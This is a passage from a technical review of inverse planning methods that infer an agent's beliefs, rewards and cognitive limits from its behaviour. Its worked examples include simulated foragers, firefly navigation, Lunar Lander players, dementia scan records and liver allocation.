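Wu and colleagues describe the agent's assumptions as incorrect, but in this run the agent assumes the same rates that they give for the boxes. The run therefore tests whether the method can recover an agent's assumptions, not whether it can detect a mistaken one. It also shows that the method could indicate a mistake where there is none. Taken literally, the estimates imply that the agent thinks food appears about a quarter more often than it does, when the agent had the rate exactly right. Wu and colleagues attribute the discrepancies to limited data.

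Wu and colleagues then built a second agent from the estimates and compared it with the original. The two agents chose each action about equally often, spent similar amounts of time at each location, and left similar intervals between button presses and between trips. They concluded that the estimated model generates behaviour consistent with the original agent's. But the second agent behaved similarly even though its button cost was 47% too high, so similar behaviour is weak evidence that the individual parameters are right.

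A simpler agent, which stays at box 1 and presses at regular intervals timed to earn the most per step, shows how this can happen. It should wait 10 steps between presses with the original agent's values and 11 with the estimated values. Changing only the food rates to their estimates would shorten the wait to 8 steps, and changing only the button cost would lengthen it to 14. The errors therefore change the wait in opposite directions and nearly cancel out. In a later version of the experiment, where colours at the boxes hint at whether they hold food, Wu and colleagues likewise describe a higher button cost making up for a belief that food is more plentiful.

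### One policy network for every set of assumptions

Step 2 takes the most computation, because the computer must solve the whole planning problem again each time $\theta$ changes. According to Rawat and Rust, each sweep of the standard solution method takes a number of operations proportional to the square of the number of states. Sorting beliefs into levels makes the number of states grow quickly as boxes are added. With ten levels per box, two boxes have 100 combinations of beliefs and five have 100,000, so a sweep takes about a million times as long with five boxes. The method is unworkable for an agent that steers smoothly through space.

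Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, solve the planning problem for all values of $\theta$ at once. They train two neural networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward each action will bring. Both networks take $\theta$ and the belief state as inputs. The researchers keep drawing new random values of $\theta$ during training, so the actor learns what to do under each set of assumptions. The trained actor is a smooth function of $\theta$, so a computer can calculate how a small change in any assumption would alter the likelihood of the recorded actions. The fitting procedure then adjusts $\theta$ to increase that likelihood, without any further planning.

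The test task comes from neuroscience experiments in virtual reality. A target, called a firefly, flashes briefly on the ground, and the agent has to travel to where it was and stop. The moving texture of the ground gives the agent a rough sense of its speed, but there are no landmarks, so the agent must keep track of its position by adding up its movements.

In the simplest version, the agent moves along a line and gets no observations at all. It believes that its distance from the target has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, which change with each action $a$ as

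$$\mu_{t+1} = \mu_t + g\,a, \qquad \sigma^2_{t+1} = \sigma^2_t + \sigma_0^2.$$

The two unknowns are the gain $g$, which is how far the agent thinks an action carries it, and the noise $\sigma_0$, which is how unpredictable it thinks its movements are. An agent that overestimates its gain by 20% will stop about five sixths of the way to the target. The assumed noise affects how confident the agent is about where it is, and so whether a distant target seems worth the effort. A record of stopping points and abandoned trips can therefore provide evidence about both assumptions.

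Daptardar and colleagues simulated agents with various parameters and tried to recover those parameters. They calculated a 95% confidence interval for each estimate from how sharply the likelihood peaked. In the one-dimensional task, the interval almost always contained the true value. They reported similar success in two dimensions, where they fitted separate gains for moving forward and turning. The recovered beliefs about the firefly's location also closely matched the agents' actual beliefs.

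An experimenter who can see where an agent is still doesn't know what the agent sensed, because the noise in its senses is private. Daptardar and colleagues filled the gap with the single most probable observation at each step. In a follow-up with the same title, Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020) averaged over many possibilities instead. They simulated 50 sequences of observations $o^{(l)}$ that the agent might have had, computed the beliefs $b^{(l)}$ that each would have produced, and chose

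$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta \sum_{l=1}^{50}\sum_{t}\Big[\log O\big(o_t^{(l)} \mid s_t;\theta\big) + \log \pi\big(a_t \mid b_t^{(l)};\theta\big)\Big].$$

Here $s_t$ is the agent's true situation, which the experimenter sees, and $\pi$ is the trained actor's policy. The first term measures how plausible the imagined observations are in that situation, and the second measures how well the resulting beliefs explain the action. The formula omits the environment's true workings because they are the same for every candidate $\theta$.

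The estimates came close to the simulated agents' true parameters when the data covered 500 fireflies, with 5 to 15 recorded steps for each. Kwon and colleagues consider this a realistic amount of data, since animals in these experiments repeat the task hundreds of times. With less data, the likelihood surface was rougher and its peak was further from the true parameters.

This approach moves the computation needed for planning to the start. The networks have to learn good behaviour across the whole range of assumptions, including many that the observed agent doesn't hold, and each additional parameter makes that range larger. Once trained, the same networks can fit any number of agents on the task. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published the 2020 paper, called the idea of solving the planning problem only once "clever and elegant". The same reviewer considered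 recovery on synthetic data a necessary but not sufficient first step, and pointed out that a simpler model of the firefly task already existed for comparison.

That criticism seems fair. The simulated agents in these tests came from the same family of models that the researchers then searched, so an exact match always existed. A real agent may not match any model in that family.

### Known goals, unknown dynamics

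Reddy and colleagues avoid confusing false assumptions with unusual rewards by setting the goals themselves. In their experiments, the agent sees the true state of the environment and the researcher knows the reward, so the only unknown is what the agent thinks its actions will do (its internal dynamics).

Their algorithm, inverse soft Q-learning, also avoids solving a new planning problem for each candidate. It learns two things together: a table or neural network $Q_i$ that gives the value of each action in task $i$, and a single model of the internal dynamics, $T_\phi$, that all the tasks share. It minimises

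$$-\sum_i \sum_{(s,a)} \log \pi_i(a \mid s) \;+\; \frac{\rho}{2}\sum_i \sum_{s,a} \delta_i(s,a)^2,$$

where

$$\delta_i(s,a) = Q_i(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T_\phi}\big[R_i(s,a,s') + \gamma V_i(s')\big].$$

The first part is small when the values $Q_i$ make the recorded actions probable under softmax choice. The second part is small when those values are consistent with the known reward $R_i$ and the internal dynamics. Here $V_i$ is the value of the state the agent expects to reach, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $\rho$ sets how heavily inconsistency counts. The values may be inconsistent with any sensible plan at the start of the search, but the values and the dynamics become consistent with each other as the total falls.

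Actions from a single task are not enough to identify what a person believes about the controls. If someone presses buttons to reach a particular square on a grid, we can explain any press by assuming they believed that button would take them straight there. This explanation fits every record of the task, but it fails once the same person heads for a different square, since one button cannot lead straight to both. Reddy and colleagues tested this on a grid of 49 squares with simulated users who were mistaken about what the buttons did. They recovered the mistaken beliefs more accurately as they included more target squares.

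In another simulation, the user had to steer an object to a target and believed it would stop as soon as they released the controls. But the object kept moving, so it overshot the target and swung back and forth around it. The algorithm recovered the user's false belief, setting the inertia in their assumed model to zero.

Twelve human volunteers then played *Lunar Lander*, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each of the nine possible landing sites was a separate task, and each person attempted every task five times. The players crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity. Their actions made more sense if they assumed the game ran more slowly than it did.

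Reddy and colleagues tested this finding by using it to help the players. When a player fired a thruster, the computer worked out where the craft would have gone in the slower game, then took the action that would best produce that result in the real one. Players landed successfully far more often with this help and crashed far less often (p < 0.0001 for both). They also rated whether the game had carried out their intended actions, giving an average of 5.25 out of 7 with help and 2.75 without.

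This is a stronger test than predicting more of the same actions, because the inferred assumption had to be useful for something new. It still doesn't establish that the players had a false belief about the game's speed. A player who understands the physics but can't react quickly enough may also act as if the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because the full calculation is too demanding. The help also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which might benefit any player. Since the study compared this help only with no help, it can't show how much of the improvement depended on inferring the right assumption.

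The three experiments differ in what the researchers could see and what they had to infer:

| | Foraging (Wu and colleagues) | Fireflies (Kwon and colleagues) | Lunar Lander (Reddy and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's actions | Seen | Seen | Seen |
| Agent's observations | Seen | Hidden | Seen (the full state) |
| Agent's beliefs about the current state | Hidden | Hidden | Not needed |
| Rewards | Inferred | Inferred | Known |
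| Assumed dynamics | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred |

### How a fit can go wrong

Some planning problems are too hard to solve for even one candidate $\theta$. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that, in the worst case, the computation needed to solve a problem with continuous states grows exponentially with the number of variables, whatever the algorithm. Neural networks can approximate the solution in many practical cases, but then the researcher is comparing the agent with an approximation. If the actor network performs badly under some set of assumptions, those assumptions will fit poorly even when the agent holds them, and the search will settle on others. Approximating the belief update can cause the same problem. Daptardar and Kwon both describe beliefs by a mean and a spread, using a standard approximation called an extended Kalman filter. Kwon and colleagues checked it against a more flexible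 method and found it reasonable for the firefly task, but an agent that thought the target was in one of two separate places would need a different method.

It is harder to notice that a family of models leaves out the true one, because the search always returns a best candidate. Suppose a gambler has no beliefs about swaps and leaves an arm after two losses in a row. Fitting the model to the eight pulls above gives this gambler a hazard rate of about 0.07, as it would for anyone with the same record. The mistake would show up after one win and one loss, when a gambler who assumes a rate of 0.1 already thinks the other arm is better, but the one who counts losses stays. A researcher should therefore compare overall averages and also simulate the fitted agent to look for situations in which it behaves differently from the original.

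If the fitted agent fails such a check, the family needs to be larger. Wu and colleagues suggest including structural mistakes, such as a superstition that food in one box makes food in the other more likely. Jarrett and colleagues include limits on the agent's ability to process information, to separate several biases from one another. But every new parameter increases the computation needed for planning and adds another way to explain the same actions. For their continuous tasks, Reddy and colleagues used at most seven parameters for the internal dynamics, and they say that more would require better ways of ruling out implausible answers.

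All of these fits also assume that $\theta$ stays the same throughout the record. A reviewer of the 2018 paper noted that the method cannot handle changing beliefs (NeurIPS, 2018). If a player learns the game's real speed halfway through, the method will return a single compromise value that may not describe the player at any point.

Too little data produces uncertain estimates, but how much a researcher learns depends more on how often the agent was in a situation where the assumption made a difference than on the number of recorded steps. In the foraging task, an agent that presses about every ten steps rarely leaves food long enough for it to vanish, so even thousands of steps provide little information about the rate at which it assumes food vanishes. The estimates of this rate for the two boxes were 0.0077 and 0.0124, compared with the agent's value of 0.01.

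Even unlimited data could not reveal the absolute size of an agent's rewards, because doubling every reward, every cost and the softmax temperature leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. Wu and colleagues therefore set the value of food to 1 and measure everything else against it. The trade-off between food rates and button cost is only approximate, so enough data should resolve it, but outside knowledge can resolve it much sooner. For example, an experimenter who knows that a press costs the agent 0.3 can calculate that the simplified forager should press every 8 steps if the estimated food rates are right. If it waits 10 steps, those rates are too high.

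## Inverse decision modelling

Reddy and colleagues fixed the players' goals and inferred their assumptions about the controls, whereas Wu and colleagues inferred both the rewards and the assumptions of their forager. Jarrett and colleagues built a general framework, inverse decision modelling, in which the researcher holds some parts of a decision model fixed as a standard and infers the rest from behaviour. The inferred parts can include an agent's assumptions, its rewards and limits on its ability to process information.

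### Planners and inverse planners

A planner $F$ is any procedure that takes a setting $\psi$ and a description of an agent $\theta$ and returns the agent's behaviour, $\phi = F(\psi, \theta)$. The setting specifies the possible states, actions and observations. The description covers everything about the agent that affects its choices, such as what it wants, what it assumes about the environment and how well it can plan. For the diagnostician, the planner could be a program that solves the POMDP. Given the clinic's rewards and an assumed test accuracy of 80%, it returns the rule of stopping at a lead of two.

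An inverse planner, $G$, works backwards from behaviour. The researcher first splits $\theta$ into a normative part, $\theta_{\text{norm}}$, whose values stay fixed, and a descriptive part, $\theta_{\text{desc}}$, whose values are unknown. If $D$ measures the mismatch between two behaviours, then

$$G(\phi_{\text{demo}}, \theta_{\text{norm}}) = \arg\min_{\theta_{\text{desc}}} D\big(\phi_{\text{demo}},\; F(\psi, (\theta_{\text{norm}}, \theta_{\text{desc}}))\big),$$

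where $\phi_{\text{demo}}$ is the observed behaviour. Running the planner on the result gives

$$\phi_{\text{imit}} = F\big(\psi, (\theta_{\text{norm}},\, G(\phi_{\text{demo}}, \theta_{\text{norm}}))\big).$$

Jarrett and colleagues call the combined operation a projection. It replaces the observed behaviour with the closest behaviour the model can express, much as dropping a perpendicular from a point to a plane gives the nearest point on the plane.

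Suppose a diagnostician always orders five tests and accepts the majority result. A researcher fixes the clinic's rewards and infers only the test accuracy that the diagnostician assumes. No assumed accuracy makes the five-test policy optimal, because an optimal diagnostician stops testing as soon as one result leads by enough. The inverse planner will still return the accuracy whose stopping rule best matches the recorded decisions. That accuracy identifies the member of the model family that the diagnostician most resembles, but it needn't match anything the diagnostician assumes.

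Different parameter values may match the observed behaviour exactly. For example, the diagnostician who waits for a lead of three could be assuming any accuracy from 60% to 74%.

### Choosing what to hold fixed

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning is the special case where the reward is the only descriptive parameter. The other parameters are normative and usually set to their ideal values, so the agent is assumed to see the true state, know how the environment works and plan perfectly. Jarrett and colleagues found that virtually all the earlier methods they surveyed inferred only rewards and assumed that the agent could see the full state. These methods differ mainly in how they measure the mismatch between observed and modelled behaviour. Some compare action probabilities, which amounts to using the likelihood, and others compare the total reward earned or how often the agent visits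 each state.

Economists often make a similar choice about beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe the assumption of rational expectations, under which an agent's beliefs match the true probabilities. A researcher who makes this assumption can estimate the probabilities from data and treat the agent's beliefs as known.

Beliefs are easier to infer when the reward is fixed. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that inferred servers' beliefs about how serve direction affected their chance of winning. The researchers could reasonably set the reward to 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. They also restricted the form the beliefs could take, because a known reward alone is not enough to infer them.

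Few jobs have rewards as clear as those of tennis. If a researcher fixes the wrong reward, the error distorts the inferred descriptive parameters. For example, suppose the diagnostician from the opening section privately assigns a misdiagnosis a penalty of 27, and so stops testing at a lead of two. A researcher who fixes the penalty at 36 and infers only the assumed accuracy will conclude that the diagnostician overrates the test. Reward learning makes the opposite mistake when it infers a lower penalty for a diagnostician who actually overrates the test.

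The descriptive part need not contain beliefs or rewards. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) models drivers who plan with a simplified version of the traffic around them, and infers the strength of three heuristics that shape the simplification. In a test with 215 randomly chosen combinations of strengths, the method reliably recovered these biases from the actions of simulated drivers in road scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo. The study covers only errors caused by simplification, although people's driving may also reflect other biases or limits on what they perceive.

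### Agents with limited capacity

Jarrett and colleagues worked out one use of the framework in detail. In this use, which they call bounded rational control, the agent is unsure how the environment works and can process only a limited amount of information.

Let $m$ be one complete account of the environment, including how its state changes and how accurate the observations are. An unbiased reading of the agent's past experience would assign each account a probability, $\tilde\sigma(m)$. The agent may use different probabilities, $\sigma(m \mid b, a)$, which can depend on its current belief state $b$ and action $a$. Its behaviour then follows from two policies:

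- The decision policy, $\pi(a \mid b)$, chooses an action.
- The recognition policy, $\rho(b' \mid b, a, o)$, updates the belief after an observation $o$. It applies Bayes' rule under each account and weights the results by $\sigma$.

The agent therefore applies Bayes' rule correctly, but it can still reach biased beliefs because it gives the wrong weight to some models of the environment.

Both policies are costly. Jarrett and colleagues measure the costs with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as $p$ moves away from $q$. There are three costs, each averaged over the situations the agent encounters:

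- Decision complexity, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tilde\pi)$, measures how far the agent's choices depart from a default $\tilde\pi$, such as a clinical guideline.
- Specification complexity, $D_{\text{KL}}(\sigma \,\|\, \tilde\sigma)$, measures how far its picture of the environment departs from the unbiased one.
- Recognition complexity, $D_{\text{KL}}(\varrho_m \,\|\, \tilde\varrho)$, measures the surprise involved in moving to a new belief. Here $\varrho_m$ is the distribution of beliefs the agent could hold next under account $m$, and $\tilde\varrho$ is a default distribution.

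The agent seeks as much reward as it can get while keeping each cost within a budget. The parameters $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\eta$ act as prices that convert the three costs into units of reward. To find the best policies, a computer repeats the following calculation until the values stop changing:

$$K(b,a,m) = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\eta \log\frac{\varrho_m(b' \mid b,a)}{\tilde\varrho(b')} + \gamma V(b')\Big],$$

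$$Q(b,a) = \mathbb{E}[r(s,a)] + \beta \log \sum_m \tilde\sigma(m)\, e^{K(b,a,m)/\beta},$$

$$V(b) = \alpha \log \sum_a \tilde\pi(a)\, e^{Q(b,a)/\alpha}.$$

$K$ is the future value of an action if account $m$ is true, $Q$ combines the accounts into a single value for the action, and $V$ combines the actions into a value for the belief state. The factor $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The resulting policies are

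$$\pi^*(a \mid b) = \frac{\tilde\pi(a)\, e^{Q(b,a)/\alpha}}{\sum_{a'} \tilde\pi(a')\, e^{Q(b,a')/\alpha}},$$

$$\rho^*(b' \mid b,a,o) = \sum_m \sigma^*(m \mid b,a)\,\rho_m(b' \mid b,a,o), \qquad \sigma^*(m \mid b,a) \propto \tilde\sigma(m)\, e^{K(b,a,m)/\beta},$$

where $\rho_m$ is the Bayesian update under account $m$. If the default $\tilde\pi$ gives all actions the same probability, the decision policy is ordinary softmax choice with temperature $\alpha$. The formula for $\sigma^*$ has the same shape, but it chooses among accounts of the environment and favours the ones that promise more reward.

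Jarrett and colleagues want to measure flexibility ($1/\alpha$), optimism ($1/\beta$) and adaptivity ($1/\eta$). Each trait is the inverse of its parameter, so a larger parameter means less of the trait.

| | Close to zero, positive | Very large, positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ | Always takes the best-valued action | Sticks to the default choices | Seeks out low rewards |
| $\beta$ | Assumes the most favourable account | Neutral about the environment | Pessimistic |
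| $\eta$ | Adapts its beliefs freely | Avoids surprise | Seeks surprise |

Several familiar agents are special cases. With $\alpha$ and $\eta$ near zero and a very large $\beta$, the agent maximises reward without distorting its knowledge. A negative $\beta$ gives a cautious agent that plans for the environment to be worse than expected, as in the branch of engineering called robust control.

### How optimism distorts a belief

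Suppose the diagnostician has a patient who is equally likely to be ill or healthy, and can order one last test before having to make a diagnosis. Past experience suggests that the test is 60%, 70% or 80% accurate, with equal probability. After the 5% discount, the diagnosis that follows the test is worth −8.0, −3.6 or 0.8 on average, depending on which accuracy is right. If changing beliefs costs nothing, the formula for $\sigma^*$ gives these probabilities:

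| $\beta$ | 60% accurate | 70% accurate | 80% accurate | Average assumed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1% | 99% | 79.9% |
| 4 | 8% | 23% | 69% | 76.1% |
| 10 | 20% | 31% | 48% | 72.8% |
| Infinite | 33% | 33% | 33% | 70.0% |
| −4 | 69% | 23% | 8% | 63.9% |

When $\beta$ is 1, the diagnostician is almost certain that the test is as good as it could be, and will overreact to its result. An agent is optimistic in this model if it believes the environment will help it earn its reward. A diagnostician rewarded for correct diagnoses is therefore optimistic when they overrate the test, whatever they expect to happen to the patient.

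### Fitting the parameters

To fit the model, Jarrett and colleagues use the likelihood of the recorded actions, each conditioned only on what the agent had already seen and done. Up to a constant, its logarithm is

$$\log L(\theta_{\text{desc}}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi^*(a_t \mid b_t),$$

where the recognition policy computes each belief $b_t$ from the one before. The best parameters are those that maximise this sum. The equation in the paper shows a minimum instead, which would select the parameters that made the recorded actions least probable. It is evidently a slip, since minimising a mismatch between action probabilities is the same as maximising the likelihood.

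The formula requires a single belief at each step. If $\sigma^*$ is spread over several accounts, their Bayesian updates can lead to several beliefs. A general method would have to average over these with expectation-maximisation, as Wu and colleagues did for their forager. Jarrett and colleagues avoid this by treating the update as deterministic, which is exact when one account has nearly all the weight but only an approximation when the agent is unsure.

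### Two hasty diagnosticians

The opening section described two simulated diagnosticians who tended to commit after two positive tests instead of three. In this model's terms, the one who overreacted to results was too optimistic, and the one with the lower threshold was not adaptive enough. Jarrett and colleagues generated 1,000 patient records with the same test accuracy and rewards as in that section.

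A diagnostician who dislikes changing their beliefs has a reason to stop testing and make a diagnosis early, because every test forces a change. Even a very slight dislike, equivalent to an extra penalty of 0.15 per test, would be enough to make stopping at a lead of two the best policy.

Reward learning could explain either diagnostician's haste only by changing the reward. An optimal diagnostician who knows that the test is 70% accurate will stop at a lead of two for any penalty between about 11 and 32, or a penalty-to-reward ratio between 1.1 and 3.2. Both ratios estimated by reward learning, 2.70 and 2.60, fall within that range. The fuller model, which held the reward at its true value, did distinguish the two diagnosticians, attributing one's haste to optimism and the other's to low adaptivity.

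The diagnosticians' less frequent choices make it possible to tell them apart. If they followed strict rules and stopped at the same lead, their records would be identical. The table below gives the probability of an immediate diagnosis at each lead, for softmax choice with a temperature of 1. For simplicity, a fixed penalty of 0.42 per test represents the dislike of changing beliefs. This value was chosen so that the unadaptive diagnostician matches the optimistic one at a lead of two.

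| Lead | Unbiased | Assumes the test is 80% accurate | Dislikes changing beliefs | Treats a misdiagnosis as costing 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| 2 | 41% | 62% | 62% | 58% |
| 3 | 77% | 81% | 85% | 80% |

Among 1,000 patients, the optimistic diagnostician would diagnose about 18 after a single test, and the unadaptive one about 42. That difference is large enough to tell them apart, but with 100 patients the figures would be about 2 and 4, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

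The separation therefore depends on how well softmax choice describes the agent's mistakes. If a real clinician sometimes diagnosed after one test because the waiting room was full, the fitted parameters could wrongly indicate a dislike of changing beliefs. This problem did not arise with the simulated diagnosticians because they came from the same family of models that the researchers fitted.

The separation also depends on fixing the reward. In the simplified version above, disliking a change of belief by 0.42 is exactly the same as treating a test as costing 1.42. If the researcher had let the cost of a test vary too, no amount of data could have distinguished these two explanations. In the full model, the penalty for changing beliefs varies with the situation, so the two explanations are not equivalent, but they are similar enough that distinguishing them takes a lot of data.

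### Dementia patients and their scans

Jarrett and colleagues also applied the model to records of 1,737 patients from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, or ADNI, a long-running North American study. A patient's hidden state was normal function, mild impairment or dementia. At each step, the modelled clinician either ordered an MRI brain scan, which is informative but costly, or did without one. With the rewards fixed, the fit gave these values of $\beta$:

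| Patients | $\beta$ | Optimism, $1/\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.86 | 0.26 |
| With the ApoE4 genetic risk factor | 601.74 | 0.0017 |
| Female | 920.70 | 0.0011 |
| Older than 75 | 2,265.30 | 0.0004 |

Jarrett and colleagues take this to mean that clinicians were much less optimistic about the three subgroups, and least optimistic about patients over 75. A large $\beta$ means little optimism, so the clinicians' beliefs about these subgroups were close to neutral. Extreme pessimism would have required a negative $\beta$ close to zero.

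The differences between the subgroups are also much smaller than they look. In the example of the last test, a $\beta$ of 3.86 raises the average assumed accuracy from 70% to 76.3%, which is a substantial bias, while the three larger values raise it only to 70.05%, 70.03% and 70.01%. The dementia model has different rewards, so these percentages do not apply to it directly, but values this large will still have slight effects unless the stakes are enormous. Only the difference between the value for all patients and the rest of the table could matter.

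Even that contrast is hard to interpret, because clinicians in the study had little control over who was scanned. ADNI (2010), the protocol for the study's third phase, describes a natural history study, in which researchers follow patients without treating them. As amended in 2015, the protocol prescribes an MRI scan every two years for all participants except those who had Alzheimer's disease when they enrolled, who no longer had clinic visits. Each participant's schedule of procedures depends on their diagnosis at screening (ADNI, *Protocols, Phases, and Schedules*) and on whether they are new or continuing from an earlier phase (ADNI, *Schedules and rollovers*).

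Such schedules can create patterns that look like clinical judgement. Under the amended protocol, participants who enrolled with normal cognition and had not declined came in every two years and were due for a scan at every visit. Those with mild impairment came in every year and were due for a scan at every other visit. If a model treated each visit as a decision, clinicians would appear to scan healthy people twice as readily as impaired ones. Clinicians treating any subgroup with a different mix of diagnoses would then seem to have different attitudes.

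Departures from the schedule may not be the clinicians' choices either. The protocol lets participants stay in the study if they are no longer willing or able to have scans. The record looks the same whether an older patient declined a scan or a clinician saw no need for one.

Hüyük published the code for both studies, so researchers with access to the ADNI data can recompute the $\beta$ values. But solving the problem would require either records from ordinary clinics where doctors decide for themselves whether to order a scan, or a model that includes the study's schedule and treats only departures from it as decisions.

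### What an as-if description supports

Jarrett and colleagues choose their model's structure to make the result understandable, and they offer the parameters only as an as-if description. On this reading, a $\beta$ of 3.86 means only that, among the agents this model can express, an optimistic one best matches the recorded scans.

A hospital could still use such a description to compare two departments that face similar patients under the same rules, and a large difference in $\beta$ would be a reason to look at their decisions more closely. But the difference would not show that the clinicians in one department overrate their tests, or that telling them the true accuracy would change what they do. An unusual $\beta$ might come from a scanning schedule, a shortage of machines or patients who refuse. The as-if reading is not a claim about the clinicians' minds, but readers can easily forget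 this when the parameter is called "optimism".

Jarrett and colleagues also accept that a researcher can learn nothing useful about an agent from its behaviour without some assumptions about how it plans. They say that whether the parameters are identifiable depends on how many of them the researcher leaves free and on how the inverse planner measures the mismatch. For example, the researcher cannot infer the scale of the rewards from behaviour. Since $\beta$ depends on that scale, as a softmax temperature does, its value can be interpreted only after the researcher has fixed the scale.

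For the remaining ambiguities, they suggest Bayesian inference, which gives a range of plausible values instead of a single best fit. The range shows how uncertain an estimate is, but Bayesian inference can't supply information that the behaviour lacks. For instance, once $\beta$ reaches several hundred, raising it further barely changes what the agent does, so the likelihood is almost flat. The estimate then depends mostly on which values the researcher considered plausible beforehand. Two researchers with the same records could report 600 and 2,000 without disagreeing about anything the clinicians did.

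## Agents that learn while they are being observed

An agent that learns while it is being observed has no single set of assumptions to infer, because its later choices rest on different assumptions from its early ones.

### Two kinds of change

The gambler kept the same assumed payout rates and hazard rate, and changed only the belief about which arm was currently better. Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, call this kind of belief a state belief and distinguish it from an environment belief, which is about how the environment works. Environment beliefs are harder to infer, because the agent may have formed them from rewards that the observer never saw.

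Suppose a diagnostician can use either an old test, which is right 70% of the time, or a new one, and uses the new test for 12 of the first 100 patients and 88 of the next 100. The diagnostician may have learned something, at first believing that the new test was right 60% of the time and then concluding from a study that it was right 80% of the time. Or the diagnostician may have been right about the new test all along, and the laboratory improved it after the first 100 patients. Both explanations fit the same choices, so to tell them apart, an observer needs to know the new test's actual accuracy in each period.

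Suppose the diagnostician did learn, but a researcher fits a single fixed belief to all 200 choices. If the diagnostician values each test at its accuracy and uses softmax choice with a temperature of 0.05, beliefs of 60% and 80% about the new test's accuracy predict the 12 and the 88 uses of that test. Over the whole record, the diagnostician used each test 100 times, so the best-fitting fixed belief is 70%. This implies that the diagnostician considers the two tests equally good, which the diagnostician never believed. The fit also gives every patient a 50% chance of getting the new test, when the real chance for the next patient is 88%.

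Fitting each half separately would give the right answers, but only if the researcher knew where to split the record. Each estimate would also use only half the data.

### Inferring a belief that evolves

Hüyük and colleagues wanted to follow such changes without choosing the splits in advance. They model the agent as a contextual bandit learner. In each round of a contextual bandit, the agent sees a description of its options (the context), picks one and receives a reward. Its choice doesn't affect later contexts, so it doesn't need to plan ahead.

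Their main application is the allocation of donated livers. When an organ arrives, the options are the patients on the waiting list, and $x_t[a]$ lists the features of patient $a$ and the organ. The expected reward for choosing that patient is $\langle \rho, x_t[a] \rangle$, a weighted sum of the features. The agent doesn't know the true weights $\rho$, and its belief about them is a normal distribution with mean $\mu_t$ and covariance $\Sigma_t$. It draws one set of weights from this distribution, makes a softmax choice as if those weights were correct, and receives a reward $r_t$. Bayes' rule then gives

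$$\Sigma_{t+1}^{-1} = \Sigma_t^{-1} + \frac{x x^{\top}}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \mu_{t+1} = \Sigma_{t+1}\Big(\Sigma_t^{-1}\mu_t + \frac{r_t\, x}{\sigma^2}\Big),$$

where $x$ describes the chosen patient and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the reward. The observer sees the contexts and choices, but not the rewards.

An observer who knew the agent's starting belief and the rewards could calculate every later belief, so the first algorithm, Bayesian ICB, treats the rewards as missing data. It starts with a guess at the true weights and the starting belief, simulates many reward sequences that fit both the guess and the recorded choices, and then adjusts the guess to make those sequences more probable. Kwon and colleagues handled the private observations in the firefly task similarly.

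The second algorithm, Nonparametric Bayesian ICB, assumes only that the agent's beliefs usually change in small steps, not that the agent follows Bayes' rule. It searches for sequences of beliefs that fit the agent's choices. It can therefore track an agent that learns badly or forgets, but it does not estimate the true weights.

Hüyük and colleagues tested both on simulated agents that chose among real patients. The table gives the average error in the inferred weights, summed over eight features, for three of the agents.

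| Method | Agent learns by Bayes' rule | Agent learns everything halfway through | Agent learns at a steady rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume equal weights throughout | 0.395 | 0.238 | 0.238 |
| Fit one fixed set of weights | 0.206 | 0.262 | 0.165 |
| Fit each fifth of the record separately | 0.369 | 0.333 | 0.289 |
| Bayesian ICB | 0.140 | 0.234 | 0.153 |
| Nonparametric Bayesian ICB | 0.178 | 0.150 | 0.134 |

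For the agent that learned everything at once, fitting one fixed set of weights was no better than ignoring the data and assuming equal weights. Splitting the record gave worse results, because each part contained too few choices. When the agent learned steadily, fitting one fixed set of weights came much closer to the performance of the new algorithms.

Using a fixed fit added more error in another simulation, in which clinicians based their decisions on waiting time, switched to a medical score for the middle third of the record, and then switched back. The fixed fit had an error of 1.158, compared with 0.308 for the nonparametric algorithm. But an existing method that searches for change points had an error of 0.310, so when changes are few and abrupt, a good method of splitting the record may be just as accurate.

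### Two decades of liver allocation

Hüyük and colleagues then applied the nonparametric algorithm to 2,500 liver donations from American transplant records covering 1995 to 2020. In 2000, two blood measurements, creatinine and INR, were among the least important features in the inferred weights. Both became much more important during the 2000s, lost importance towards the end of the decade and regained it from 2015.

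These dates match events that were not in the algorithm's input. The MELD score, which rates the severity of liver disease and gives most weight to INR and creatinine, came into use in 2002. Clinicians later used exceptions to it more often, and in 2015 an official cap limited them. Bilirubin, the third component of the score, became more important only from about 2008. Hüyük and colleagues suggest possible clinical reasons, but warn against running the method first and then looking for explanations of the trends it finds.

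The match is good evidence that the method detects real changes in behaviour, but weaker evidence that it detects changes in knowledge. MELD changed the allocation rules, so a clinician who simply followed the new rules would appear to have learned that INR matters. This difference is important for inferring what clinicians believe, though it may not be for an official who wants to know whether a policy changed practice.

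### Actions as evidence of perceived treatment effects

Sometimes the observer can also see what happened after each decision. *Inverse Online Learning* (Chan, Curth and van der Schaar, 2022) uses these outcomes to infer how an agent reacts to experience. It studies clinicians deciding whether to accept a liver offered to a patient, with the patient's survival time as the outcome.

The clinician's perceived treatment effect, $\tilde\tau_t$, is how much better they expect the patient to do with this organ than without it. The model computes it as $\langle x_t, \omega_t \rangle$, where $x_t$ describes the patient and the offer and $\omega_t$ contains the clinician's current weights. The probability of accepting is

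$$\pi(\text{accept}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(\tilde\tau_t - \beta)}},$$

so an acceptance is evidence that the clinician expected the transplant to help. Here $\alpha$ sets how consistent the choices are, and $\beta$ is the benefit at which the clinician is equally likely to accept or refuse.

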